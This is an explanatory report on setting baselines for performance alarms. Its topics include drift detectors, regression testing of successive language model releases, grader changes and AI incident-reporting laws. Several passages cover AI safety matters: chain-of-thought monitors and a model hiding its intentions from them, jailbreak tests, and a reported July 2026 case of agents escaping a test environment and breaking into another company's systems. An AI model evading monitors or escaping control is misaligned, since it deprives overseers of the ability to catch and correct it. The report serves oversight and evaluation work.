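The eight-week window was an arbitrary choice. A short window gives an imprecise baseline, and a long one is slow to adapt. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, let the data decide the length. Their method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent cases that grows as long as nothing changes:

1. Add the newest case to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, and compare their means. Do this for many possible splits.
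3. If the means differ by more than a threshold at any split, drop cases from the old end and test again.
4. When no split shows a large enough difference, treat everything left in the window as current.

The threshold depends on how much data each part contains. In the version meant for practical use, it is

ε = √((2/m) × σ² × ln(2n/δ)) + (2/(3m)) × ln(2n/δ)

Here n is the number of cases in the window, σ² is their variance, and δ sets the risk of a false cut. m equals 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts. It is small if either part is small, so a few new cases cannot cause a cut unless they are very different from the older ones. Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on the rates of false and missed detections, and give a version that uses less time and memory.

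The guarantee makes ADWIN slow. With δ at 0.002 and a year of data at 10%, the formula requires about ten weeks of cases at 13% before ADWIN cuts the window, and about 34 weeks for the rise of 0.1 point a week.

The table compares these results for a classifier that has been at 10% for a year. The DDM and ADWIN figures don't account for chance, and the four designs don't have the same false alarm rate, so small differences mean little.

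| Baseline | Sudden rise to 13% | Rise of 0.1 point a week |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10% | 4 weeks | 22 weeks |
| Mean of the previous eight weeks | Even chance within 8 weeks, then very unlikely | 30% chance within a year |
| Best so far (DDM) | 8 weeks | 25 weeks |
| Adaptive window (ADWIN) | 10 weeks | 34 weeks |

The fixed baseline does best in both columns, but the example favours it, because 10% remains the right standard throughout. If the normal level had moved for a harmless reason, the fixed chart would have raised the same alarms.

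A method's behavior after an alarm matters as much as the delay before it. Once ADWIN has dropped the old cases, its window contains only the bad weeks, so a team that dismisses the alarm will not get another if the classifier stays at 13%. DDM has the same weakness if the team restarts the counts without retraining. Both methods come from research on models that learn continuously, where dropping old data and retraining is the right response to drift. A hospital that bought a finished model usually cannot retrain it, so it should not let the software reset the baseline automatically.

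### Recalibrating an old model in a water plant

Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, show what can happen when a team moves a baseline forward by two years. They built a cyberattack detector for a small, fully working water treatment plant used for research. Here the model is the alarm, and the plant is the system it monitors.

The detector learns to reproduce normal plant data and scores each ten-second interval by how badly it fails. It then calculates how much the score has jumped since the previous interval. An alarm sounds if the jump is larger than 99.9% of the jumps in a separate set of normal data, which serves as the baseline. This should give a false alarm roughly every three hours.

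The 2015 data contain seven days of normal operation followed by four days with 41 attacks. One version of the detector used readings from the plant's sensors and equipment, and it raised alarms for 20 of the attacks. Another version used network traffic, including message contents, and raised alarms for 22.

When Koistinen and colleagues ran the 2015 sensor model on normal data from 2017, it gave three or four false alarms an hour, about ten times the intended rate. They tried keeping the model and recalculating only the alarm threshold from the 2017 data, and they also tried training a new model on the 2017 data. Both approaches kept the false alarm rate at the intended level on data from 2019, but neither detected the 2019 attacks effectively.

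Koistinen and colleagues do not say how many attacks the sensor models detected. For the network models, they report that recalibration and retraining both kept false alarms low, but that the models caught only 2 of 6 attacks. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the network model had caught only about half of the attacks in 2015, and a detector that still caught about half would catch two or fewer out of six more than a quarter of the time. It is also unclear which six attacks these were, since the study lists ten for this network dataset. The researchers themselves call the dataset a poor indicator of performance.

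They suggest that the plant's configuration changed between 2015 and 2019, so what the model had learned about how the parts work together was out of date. A new threshold cannot correct that. The change doesn't fully explain why the model trained on 2017 data also failed, unless the configuration changed again after 2017. That model was also trained on only six days of normal data, which may have been too few.

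The detector's use of jumps may also matter. Comparing each score with the one before is a rolling baseline with a window of one interval. On the 2015 sensor data, this rule raised false alarms in 0.1% of intervals and caught 20 attacks, while an ordinary threshold raised them in 0.4% and caught 15. But an attack that raises the score gradually, or keeps it high without further jumps, may trigger no alarm.

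The result is still a useful warning about recalibration. A team can always restore the false alarm rate by raising the threshold until the alarms stop, but that doesn't show that the alarm can still detect anything.

### When to reset a baseline

It is safest to reset a baseline when the team knows what changed and has decided that the new level is acceptable. The hospital that took on harder cases is one example, provided it has checked the error rate for each kind of case, and a completed repair is another. A lasting improvement also calls for a reset, even though no complaints about alarms will prompt it. Replacing the model is a separate matter because the old baseline then describes a different system.

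An unexplained alarm is a bad reason to reset the baseline, even if it recurs. Huberts and colleagues consider it safe to continue updating after an alarm if the analyst can identify and remove the bad observations. They say updating is often inadvisable if nobody can tell a false alarm from a real one. Capizzi and Masarotto advise reviewing all the data collected so far, as in an initial review of the reference period, and estimating the baseline again from the data that remain after that review.

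Several small resets can do as much damage as one large one. Suppose the team resets the weekly classifier's baseline every year and each time accepts a half-point rise as too small to matter. After four years the baseline has risen from 10% to 12%, as it would have with a rolling baseline. The team should compare each proposed baseline with last year's, the original, and the absolute floor. If the floor allows at most 11% errors, the third reset, to 11.5%, would fail.

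Before the new limits take effect, the team should also repeat the backtest with planted declines. The water plant's recalibrated models would have passed a check that counted only false alarms.

If a system's normal level moves, it can make sense to run a rolling chart for sudden changes and a fixed chart for slow ones. The fixed chart's limit can be wider, since it only has to catch changes that have built up over months. Running both charts causes some extra false alarms. If the normal level is steady, the fixed chart catches sudden changes just as well, so the rolling chart adds little.

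### Who should approve a reset, and what should they record?

A reset that raises the limit also silences an alarm, so the people who answer the alarms should not be able to approve it alone. Neither should the system's supplier, which has an interest in fewer alarms. In a hospital, the person responsible for the department's quality of care could approve it after someone with statistical training checks the new reference data. A reset that lowers the limit needs less scrutiny, since its main risk is more false alarms. If every reset needs a committee, though, the team will put off necessary ones and a fixed baseline will go out of date.

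The record has to let a later reader reconstruct the alarm. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* lists what a claim about false alarms has to specify: the chart, the estimator, the amount of reference data, the state of the process, the quantity being claimed, its target and the probability of meeting that target. For the weekly classifier, the entry might read: "We use a Shewhart chart with an upper limit of 3.2 standard errors. The baseline is the mean error rate over 52 weeks (26,000 cases) with no known faults. The average run length is at least 740 weeks, with 90% probability."

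When the team resets the baseline, it should record the dates of the old and new reference periods, both baselines, both limits, the reason for the change, who approved it, and any alarms that were still unexplained. It should also keep the old reference data, or at least the weekly counts, so that someone can later calculate how far the baseline has moved since the beginning, or restore the old limit if the reset was a mistake.

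## What is the baseline when the model itself keeps being replaced?

A hospital that uses one model for years can compare it with its own past. This is harder with a language model, because the provider may change the model, its standing instructions (the system prompt) or the software that runs it every few weeks. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests to keep up. Some versions of a language model service don't last much longer than four weeks, and four weeks of labels gave the weekly classifier a poor baseline.

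Providers usually run the new model and the previous one on the same test prompts and use the previous model's score as the baseline.

### The previous model as the baseline

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is a typical example. A system card is a report on a model's tests and safeguards that the developer publishes at release. OpenAI names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model to compare with, since there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. These are some of the results, where higher is better:

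| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health conversations (HealthBench) | – | 63.3% | 62.6% |
| Harder health conversations | – | 42.0% | 40.1% |
| Health answers, points doctors agree on | – | 94.5% | 96.6% |
| Safe answers on cybersecurity, real user prompts | 86.6% | 96.6% | 97.8% |
| Safe answers on cybersecurity, synthetic prompts | 93.0% | 99.3% | 98.7% |

OpenAI describes the last result as slightly worse but "within an acceptable range". It doesn't give the range or the number of prompts, so readers can't tell whether the drop could be due to chance. The share of unsafe answers nearly doubled, from 0.7% to 1.3%, but was still far below GPT-5.1's 7.0%.

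OpenAI reran the older models for the card instead of copying their published scores. This is good practice because it gives every model the same test under the same conditions. But OpenAI used the latest version of each older model, which may differ from the version it first released. If an update had lowered GPT-5.2's score by a point since launch, GPT-5.4 could match the updated version and still score a point below the one OpenAI originally approved.

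The choice of prompts can also favour the new model. OpenAI built one set of safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If a model fails 5% of prompts more or less at random and the developer collects those failures into a test, a successor that is no better overall would pass most of them. OpenAI also ran a test that avoided this problem, in which GPT-5.4 wrote the last reply in recent conversations between users and GPT-5.2. But the earlier replies still came from GPT-5.2, and people may ask a new model for different things.

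Sometimes the result depends on which predecessor the developer picks. In OpenAI's simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 73% of the scenarios, compared with 47% for GPT-5.2 and 80% for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. Attack ability therefore either rose a lot or fell slightly, depending on the baseline. The 47% is also too low for a fair comparison, because OpenAI lists no result for GPT-5.2 in four of the 15 scenarios and appears to have counted them as failures. In the 11 scenarios with results for both models, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 7 and GPT-5.4 in 10.

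### How small losses add up

Suppose a developer's model gives safe answers to 95% of test prompts, and the developer accepts a new version if it scores at most one point below the previous one. If each new version scores exactly one point lower, the eighth scores 87%. The share of unsafe answers has then risen from 5% to 13% without triggering an alarm.

A developer can tolerate losses like this without deciding to. Suppose the test has 1,000 prompts and the developer holds back a release only if its score is significantly lower than the previous release's, at the 5% level. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about one point, so the developer will hold back the release only if the observed drop exceeds about 1.6 points. A version that is truly 1.6 points worse will pass half the time.

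The developer could instead require evidence that the new version is at most one point worse. With 1,000 prompts, a version that is exactly as good as the last would then fail about three times in four. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the test needs about 5,900 prompts for each version. (It needs fewer if both versions tend to fail on the same prompts, because the developer can compare them prompt by prompt.)

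### Biocreep

Medical statisticians know this problem from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by no more than a set margin. Doctors may accept a slightly less effective drug if it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, describes biocreep, in which small losses can add up unnoticed when drug B is non-inferior to drug A and drug C is non-inferior to drug B. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about coronary stents and heart valves that manufacturers test only against the previous generation.

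It is less clear how often biocreep happens in medicine. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, collected the results of 63 completed trials and found that the new treatments were on average slightly better than the old ones. They concluded that biocreep was "not imminent, at least on average". Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, simulated 174 trials with their actual margins. Assuming that 69% of new treatments were worse than the standard one to begin with, they found that a treatment that passed the median trial had a 56% chance of being worse. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding, and when they lowered it to 50%, the average chance was 36%.

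AI developers can update a model much faster than drug companies can replace a drug. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied what would happen if a regulator approved updates to medical AI by a fixed rule. An update passed if it improved sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and worsened neither by more than five points.

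In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing models that lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. When the regulator compared each proposal only with the last approved version, it approved about nine updates on average, and sensitivity and specificity both fell from 0.79 to about 0.72. When it compared each proposal with the original model, both ended at about 0.78.

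The original model did badly as the only baseline in another simulation, where the proposals improved for a while and then alternately declined and improved. Almost any proposal could beat the original, which scored 0.70 on both measures, so the regulator kept approving proposals that had declined. The final model scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.80 when the regulator used the last approved version as the baseline.

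### Keeping an old version and a floor

Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version the regulator has approved. This worked well in both simulations, with final scores of about 0.78 in the first and 0.80 in the second. But it slowed approvals when every update was a large improvement. Average sensitivity over that simulation was 0.753, compared with 0.771 when the regulator checked only against the last version.

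A developer that releases a model every few weeks may not be able to rerun all the old ones. It can instead compare each release with the previous version, one older version and an absolute floor. In the earlier example, if the developer allows a total loss of two points from the original 95%, the third release fails at 92%. With only a floor of 90%, the decline would have continued until the sixth release, at 89%.

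The older version used as the reference should be one that performed well. If a release reaches 98%, the developer should confirm the score on fresh prompts and then make that release the new reference, as with any lasting improvement.

The comparison also needs current cases. Feng and colleagues assumed a stable patient population in most of their simulations, and their method did poorly when the ranking of the models kept changing over time. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with the automatic rule handling updates in between.

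### ChatGPT and the prime numbers

Customers of an AI service face the same problem, often without knowing when the provider has changed the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. On questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. News articles, including *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple* (Confino, 2023), reported GPT-4's decline.

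The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described a serious flaw in the test in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* All 500 test numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. Neither version was checking for divisors. The default answer had changed, and on this test that looked like a loss of ability.

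Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites:

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4, primes and composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, primes only | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| GPT-3.5, primes and composites | 49.6% | 76.2% |

The revised test still shows a large drop for GPT-4. If its accuracy on primes was the same as before, the March version must have recognised about 70% of the composites, which doesn't fit Narayanan and Kapoor's result. This is probably because they left out composites with factors below 30, which are the easiest to spot. So the same change in the model looks like a drop of 95 points, 33 points or almost nothing, depending on which numbers the test includes.

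In another test, of 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, partly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the study didn't check whether the code inside the marks was correct. They distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt). Their criticism is right about capability, but a formatting change could still break the product of a company that fed GPT-4's answers straight into another program.

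Such a company can monitor behaviour directly. Alarms on the share of "prime" answers and the share of answers with formatting marks would have detected both changes without any labels. Checking whether the model has become less capable is a separate task that requires a balanced test and some effort to find prompts that work for the new version.

### When users notice before the tests do

The service can also get worse while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in its Claude service. From 5 August 2025, the software sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. On 25 August, a configuration error caused some answers to contain stray Thai or Chinese characters. Around the same time, new code triggered a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most likely next word.

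Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late that month. Anthropic's baseline was the usual level of complaints, while each user could compare Claude's answers with those from the week before.

Anthropic's tests didn't pick up the problem. The company says this was because the tests were noisy, Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

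The small share of affected requests also makes such a fault hard to detect. At first, the routing error affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Suppose a fault raised the weekly classifier's error rate from 10% to 50%, but only on 0.8% of its cases. The overall error rate would rise to 10.3%, and the alarm would take about 300 weeks on average to sound. The people affected would meanwhile get very poor service. At Anthropic, if a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there too.

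On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the routing error much more common. The error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the live service. A separate baseline for each group of servers would also help.

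Something similar happened in 2026. On 14 April, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on complaints about Claude's performance. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in Claude Code and related products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
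- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. A bug deleted it again at every later step, so Claude forgot why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made Claude's code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogged about Anthropic's account, noted that the complaints were based on real problems, although the models did not cause them. A test of the model alone could not have found those problems.

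The three problems got through Anthropic's testing for different reasons. Tests showed that medium reasoning gave slightly worse results, but Anthropic accepted this in exchange for faster answers, a trade-off it later called wrong. Automated tests and use by staff missed the deletion bug, partly because many employees used a different version of Claude Code from the public. An unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most sessions. Several weeks of testing showed no decline from the instruction to keep answers short, but in a broader set of tests run during the investigation, one showed a 3% drop.

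If a model's success rate falls from 80% to 77% between versions, a test with 500 tasks per version has only about a 30% chance of showing a significant decline. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,300 tasks per version.

The losses also overlapped between 26 March and 7 April, when a customer could have both less reasoning and the deletion bug. An engineer who tested the second change against the version just before it would have used a baseline that already included the first loss. Anthropic now plans to test every change to the system prompt more broadly, release risky changes gradually and have more staff use the public version. These steps are sensible, but they don't include a regular comparison with a fixed older version. Running the same tasks every day on the current public version and on, say, February's version would show the combined effect of all changes since then.

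### When the grader changes

Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers, because people can't read them all. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4o to rate harmful stereotypes in GPT-5.4's answers. If a developer replaces the grader, the scores can change even if the answers don't.

Suppose the old model scored 95% with the old grader, and the new model scores 95% with a new grader. Nothing seems to have changed. The developer then has both graders score both sets of answers:

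| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's answers | 95% | 97% |
| New model's answers | 93% | 95% |

Both graders score the new model two points lower than the old one. The new grader is two points more lenient, which hid the decline. A stricter grader would instead have caused a false alarm.

This check requires the developer to store the old answers along with the prompts. Whenever the grader, its instructions or its pass mark changes, the developer needs to re-score the old answers before comparing them with the new ones. Re-scoring shows how much two graders differ but not which one is right, so people should also label a sample of the answers, including some on which the graders disagree.

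Some providers update a grading model without changing its name. A developer can detect this by regularly regrading a fixed set of stored answers. If the grading model hasn't changed, the score should stay the same apart from any randomness in the grading.

Stored answers aren't enough if the test changes, because they respond to the old prompts. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, with a harder one in which the attacker adapts over several messages. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the new test, which it could do only because it still had working copies. An outside customer may not have that option. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, in 2023 OpenAI kept dated versions of its models available for only a few months.

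### Comparing monitorability

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a second model can monitor this reasoning for misbehaviour. Monitorability is how easily the monitor can spot misbehaviour from the first model's reasoning and actions. It is a useful safeguard, but it could weaken when one model replaces another, without any change in the quality of the answers.

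For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used 13 evaluations with GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. The score is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of harmless runs that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the misbehaving runs and clears 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no harmless runs.

OpenAI compares models at similar lengths of reasoning, because longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. On average, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking but somewhat lower than the older GPT-5 Thinking. If OpenAI had compared GPT-5.4 only with GPT-5.2, the result would have looked like a small improvement.

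GPT-5.4 scored substantially lower on monitorability than GPT-5 Thinking in two groups of tests. In the Memory tests, GPT-5.4 often used a planted hint in its reasoning, and the monitor flagged it. But the grader judged that the hint had not changed the final answer, so these flags counted as false alarms. In the Anti-Scheming test, the monitor checked for suspicious behaviour in general, while the grader checked for one specific kind. After reading samples of the errors, OpenAI concluded that much of the decline probably came from these mismatches rather than from a real loss of monitorability.

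This explanation is plausible but incomplete. GPT-5 Thinking took the same tests, so a mismatch can explain the gap only if it affected GPT-5.4 more. GPT-5.4's reasoning was also much shorter in both tests, which could have made it harder to monitor. Correcting the grading and re-scoring both models' runs would help separate these explanations.

OpenAI plans to leave both tests out of future system cards until it has better versions. That is reasonable if the grading is faulty, but it also removes the tests on which GPT-5.4 did worst relative to GPT-5. When OpenAI reports an average over the remaining tests for its next model, it should recalculate the averages for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 on the same tests.

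A related measure is how well a model can control its reasoning when a user asks, for example by avoiding certain words. A model that could do this reliably might also hide its intentions from a monitor. With reasoning 10,000 characters long, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 0.3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Both rates are very low, but a developer that checked only for a large jump from the previous model could miss a slow rise over many releases, which a fixed ceiling, such as 5%, would catch.

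## How do incident reporting rules decide what is a normal rate?

Hospitals and developers choose the baselines for their own alarms, but laws also require them to report some failures to the authorities. Some of these laws use an event trigger, which requires a report after a single event such as a death. Others use a trend trigger, which requires a report when minor events become more frequent than expected, so someone has to set the expected rate.

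### Event triggers in Europe

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include software for hiring and border control, and AI safety components in products such as lifts. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

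- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, as it stood after the July 2026 amendments, a provider has to report an incident once it has established that its system caused or probably caused it. There is also a final deadline, counted from the day the provider learns of the incident.

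The start date of this duty is unclear. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But the amended timetable, which EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, postpones only three sections of Chapter III, and the duty is in Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and until those apply the duty covers hardly any systems, so it is sensible to plan for the later dates.

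A high-risk system already on the market by the start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a private employer bought hiring software in November 2027 and used it for ten years, the provider would never have to report an incident under Article 73 unless it changed the design significantly.

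Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had a separate reporting duty since 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes how its signatories will fulfil this duty. They promise to look for incidents in their own monitoring and in media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Their list of reportable incidents also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own weights out of secure storage.

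### Event triggers in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments aligning it with California's law in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

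Both laws require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident", which the laws define identically (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises the four categories of incident, three of which require actual harm: serious harm caused by tampering with a model, a catastrophic risk that comes about, and injury or major damage caused by a loss of control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

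New York sets a shorter deadline, requiring developers to report an incident as soon as they reasonably believe one has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline after learning of the incident | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | December 2027 or August 2028, in practice |
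| EU code of practice | Serious incident with a general-purpose model | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | August 2025 (the duty behind the code) |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | January 2027 |

### Do any of these rules contain a baseline?

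None of the four rules gives an expected number of incidents or a reference period, so in effect they treat zero as normal. Suppose a provider documents that its system for ranking emergency calls gives 2% of urgent calls too low a priority. If one of these mistakes leads to a death, the provider has to report it, even though the system performed as documented. This makes sense for rare and severe harms, because an authority should hear about the first one without waiting for a pattern.

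The European Commission's draft guidance compares a system with the performance its provider stated in the documentation, and counts a shortfall as a malfunction. A system with 93% accuracy has therefore malfunctioned if its provider stated 95%, but not if its provider stated 90%. The draft also lists "significant drops in accuracy" as an example, but doesn't say how large a drop has to be or which period to measure it from. A drop has to be reported only if it leads to one of the four harms.

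The draft limits reporting of fundamental rights infringements to those that interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a biometric system that "frequently" misidentifies people of a different ethnic background. Any such system makes some mistakes, and the draft gives no number, so the provider has to decide what rate counts as frequent.

The American definition has a similar gap. A model's deception counts only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the definition doesn't specify the baseline for that increase. This mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Arnold and Llerena argue that the break-in may not have met the definition. Nobody was injured, so only the deception category could apply, and they consider the increase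 in risk its hardest requirement to meet. A company could argue that earlier tests had already shown its model could do such things, so the incident did not increase the known risk.

OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office of the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) considers it reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

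Event triggers can also miss a gradual decline. A rise in the weekly classifier's error rate from 10% to 13% means about 15 more mistakes in every 500 cases. If no single mistake caused serious harm, or nobody could show that the software was responsible, the provider would have nothing to report under Article 73, however long the decline lasted.

The EU code covers near misses, which could have become serious incidents but did not. However, a signatory has to report patterns of near misses only if they are connected to a serious incident that has already happened, and it can leave them out of the first report. If near misses double and no serious incident follows, the reporting commitment doesn't require the signatory to tell anyone.

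### A trend trigger for medical devices

In the EU, AI software that helps diagnose or treat patients is usually a medical device. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Harm to patients comes under older laws, which have both kinds of trigger.

Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), contains the trend trigger. It requires manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or of side effects they already expected. These events must also be important enough to affect the balance between the device's benefits and risks.

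The manufacturer sets the expected rate. Under Article 88, the new figures are compared with the "foreseeable" frequency or severity over a specific period, which the manufacturer states in the technical documentation and product information. The manufacturer also chooses the statistical method and the observation period, and describes them in its monitoring plan. National authorities can make their own assessment and require the manufacturer to act.

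A parallel rule covers laboratory tests, including software that analyses samples. Their manufacturers must report a significant increase in "expected erroneous results", according to the European Commission's *Manufacturer Trend Report Document*, so the rule is close to an alarm on the error rate.

Manufacturers have an incentive to state a high expected rate because it leads to fewer reports, but a high rate also makes the device look worse to regulators and customers. This drawback is probably a weak deterrent for minor complaints, which rarely decide whether a hospital buys a product.

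### When do 35 complaints trigger a report?

Suppose the manufacturer of an AI tool that reads X-rays expects 20 minor complaints a month. If complaints arrive independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. A limit three standard deviations above the expected number λ is

limit = λ + 3 × √λ

If the expected number of complaints per month (λ) is 20, the limit is 33.4, so a month with 35 complaints triggers a report. If the underlying rate didn't change, the count would exceed the limit by chance about once in 31 years.

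Now suppose the tool already had a fault in the months that the manufacturer used as its reference period, and complaints averaged 30. The limit is then 46.4, and 35 complaints don't trigger a report. This is the same problem as a degraded baseline for an error rate. The exact Poisson calculation gives these average waits until a month exceeds the limit:

| True average per month | Expected 20, limit 33.4 | Expected 30, limit 46.4 |
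|---|---|---|
| 30 complaints | 4 months | 34 years |
| 35 complaints | 1.7 months | 33 months |
| 40 complaints | 1.2 months | 7 months |

A short reference period can have the same effect even if the tool had no fault. If the true average is 20 and a hundred manufacturers each estimate it from three months of complaints, about 32 of them will estimate 21.3 or more, which puts their limits above 35.

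Article 88 doesn't require manufacturers to set the threshold at three standard deviations. A manufacturer that tests at the 5% level instead would report when complaints reach 28, and would send the authorities a false alarm about every 19 months. Two manufacturers with identical devices and identical complaints can therefore have different reporting duties.

The length of the observation period also affects how soon a rise is detected. If the average rises from 20 to 25 complaints a month, a monthly check takes about 20 months to exceed its limit. For a yearly check, the expected count is 240 and the limit is 286, so a full year at the higher rate has nearly a four in five chance of exceeding it. But a yearly check is a poor way to catch a sudden fault. A CUSUM on the monthly counts would be better than either check at detecting a small, lasting rise, and the manufacturer is free to choose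 one.

Whether a rise is significant also depends on how common the events are. A manufacturer that expects 10,000 complaints a month has a limit of 10,300 and must report a rise of just over 3%. A manufacturer that expects two a month has a limit of 6.2, so complaints must more than triple before it has to report. The condition about benefits and risks should filter out trivial rises in large counts. Pooling several months helps with small counts, but nothing in the formula does.

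### Monitoring plans

The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 88 for high-risk AI outside medicine. The closest provision is the European Commission's *Article 72*, which requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on their system's performance throughout its lifetime. Providers must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider largely decides. The baseline is therefore a standard that the system has to meet, as with an absolute floor. Article 72 itself doesn't require the provider to report a decline.

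The Act originally set a deadline of February 2026 for a binding template for these plans. The amended version calls for guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. That template could usefully require providers to state the rate of incidents they expect and the reference period it is based on. If providers write their plans before the template appears, each will probably choose its own method, as medical device manufacturers do.

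The European Commission's *Recital 155* describes monitoring as key for systems that continue to learn after release. A performance figure from the original documentation may soon be out of date for such a system, so the provider would need to keep testing the current version against the original standard.

In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use. Its questions included which measures people use, where the data come from, and what triggers a closer assessment when performance changes. The request created no new duties and set no baseline, but it shows that the FDA was still gathering views in 2025 on questions that anyone setting a trend trigger has to answer.

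### More reports without more harm

The number of reports depends on how many incidents occur and what share of them users notice and report. Suppose the X-ray tool causes 40 minor incidents a month and users report half of them, which gives the expected 20. The manufacturer then adds a button for reporting problems, and users report 90%. The count rises to 36, which is over the limit, although patients are no worse off.

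The opposite case is more dangerous. If incidents rise from 40 to 60 a month but the share that users report falls from half to a third, perhaps because earlier complaints led nowhere, the count stays at 20 and doesn't show the 50% increase.

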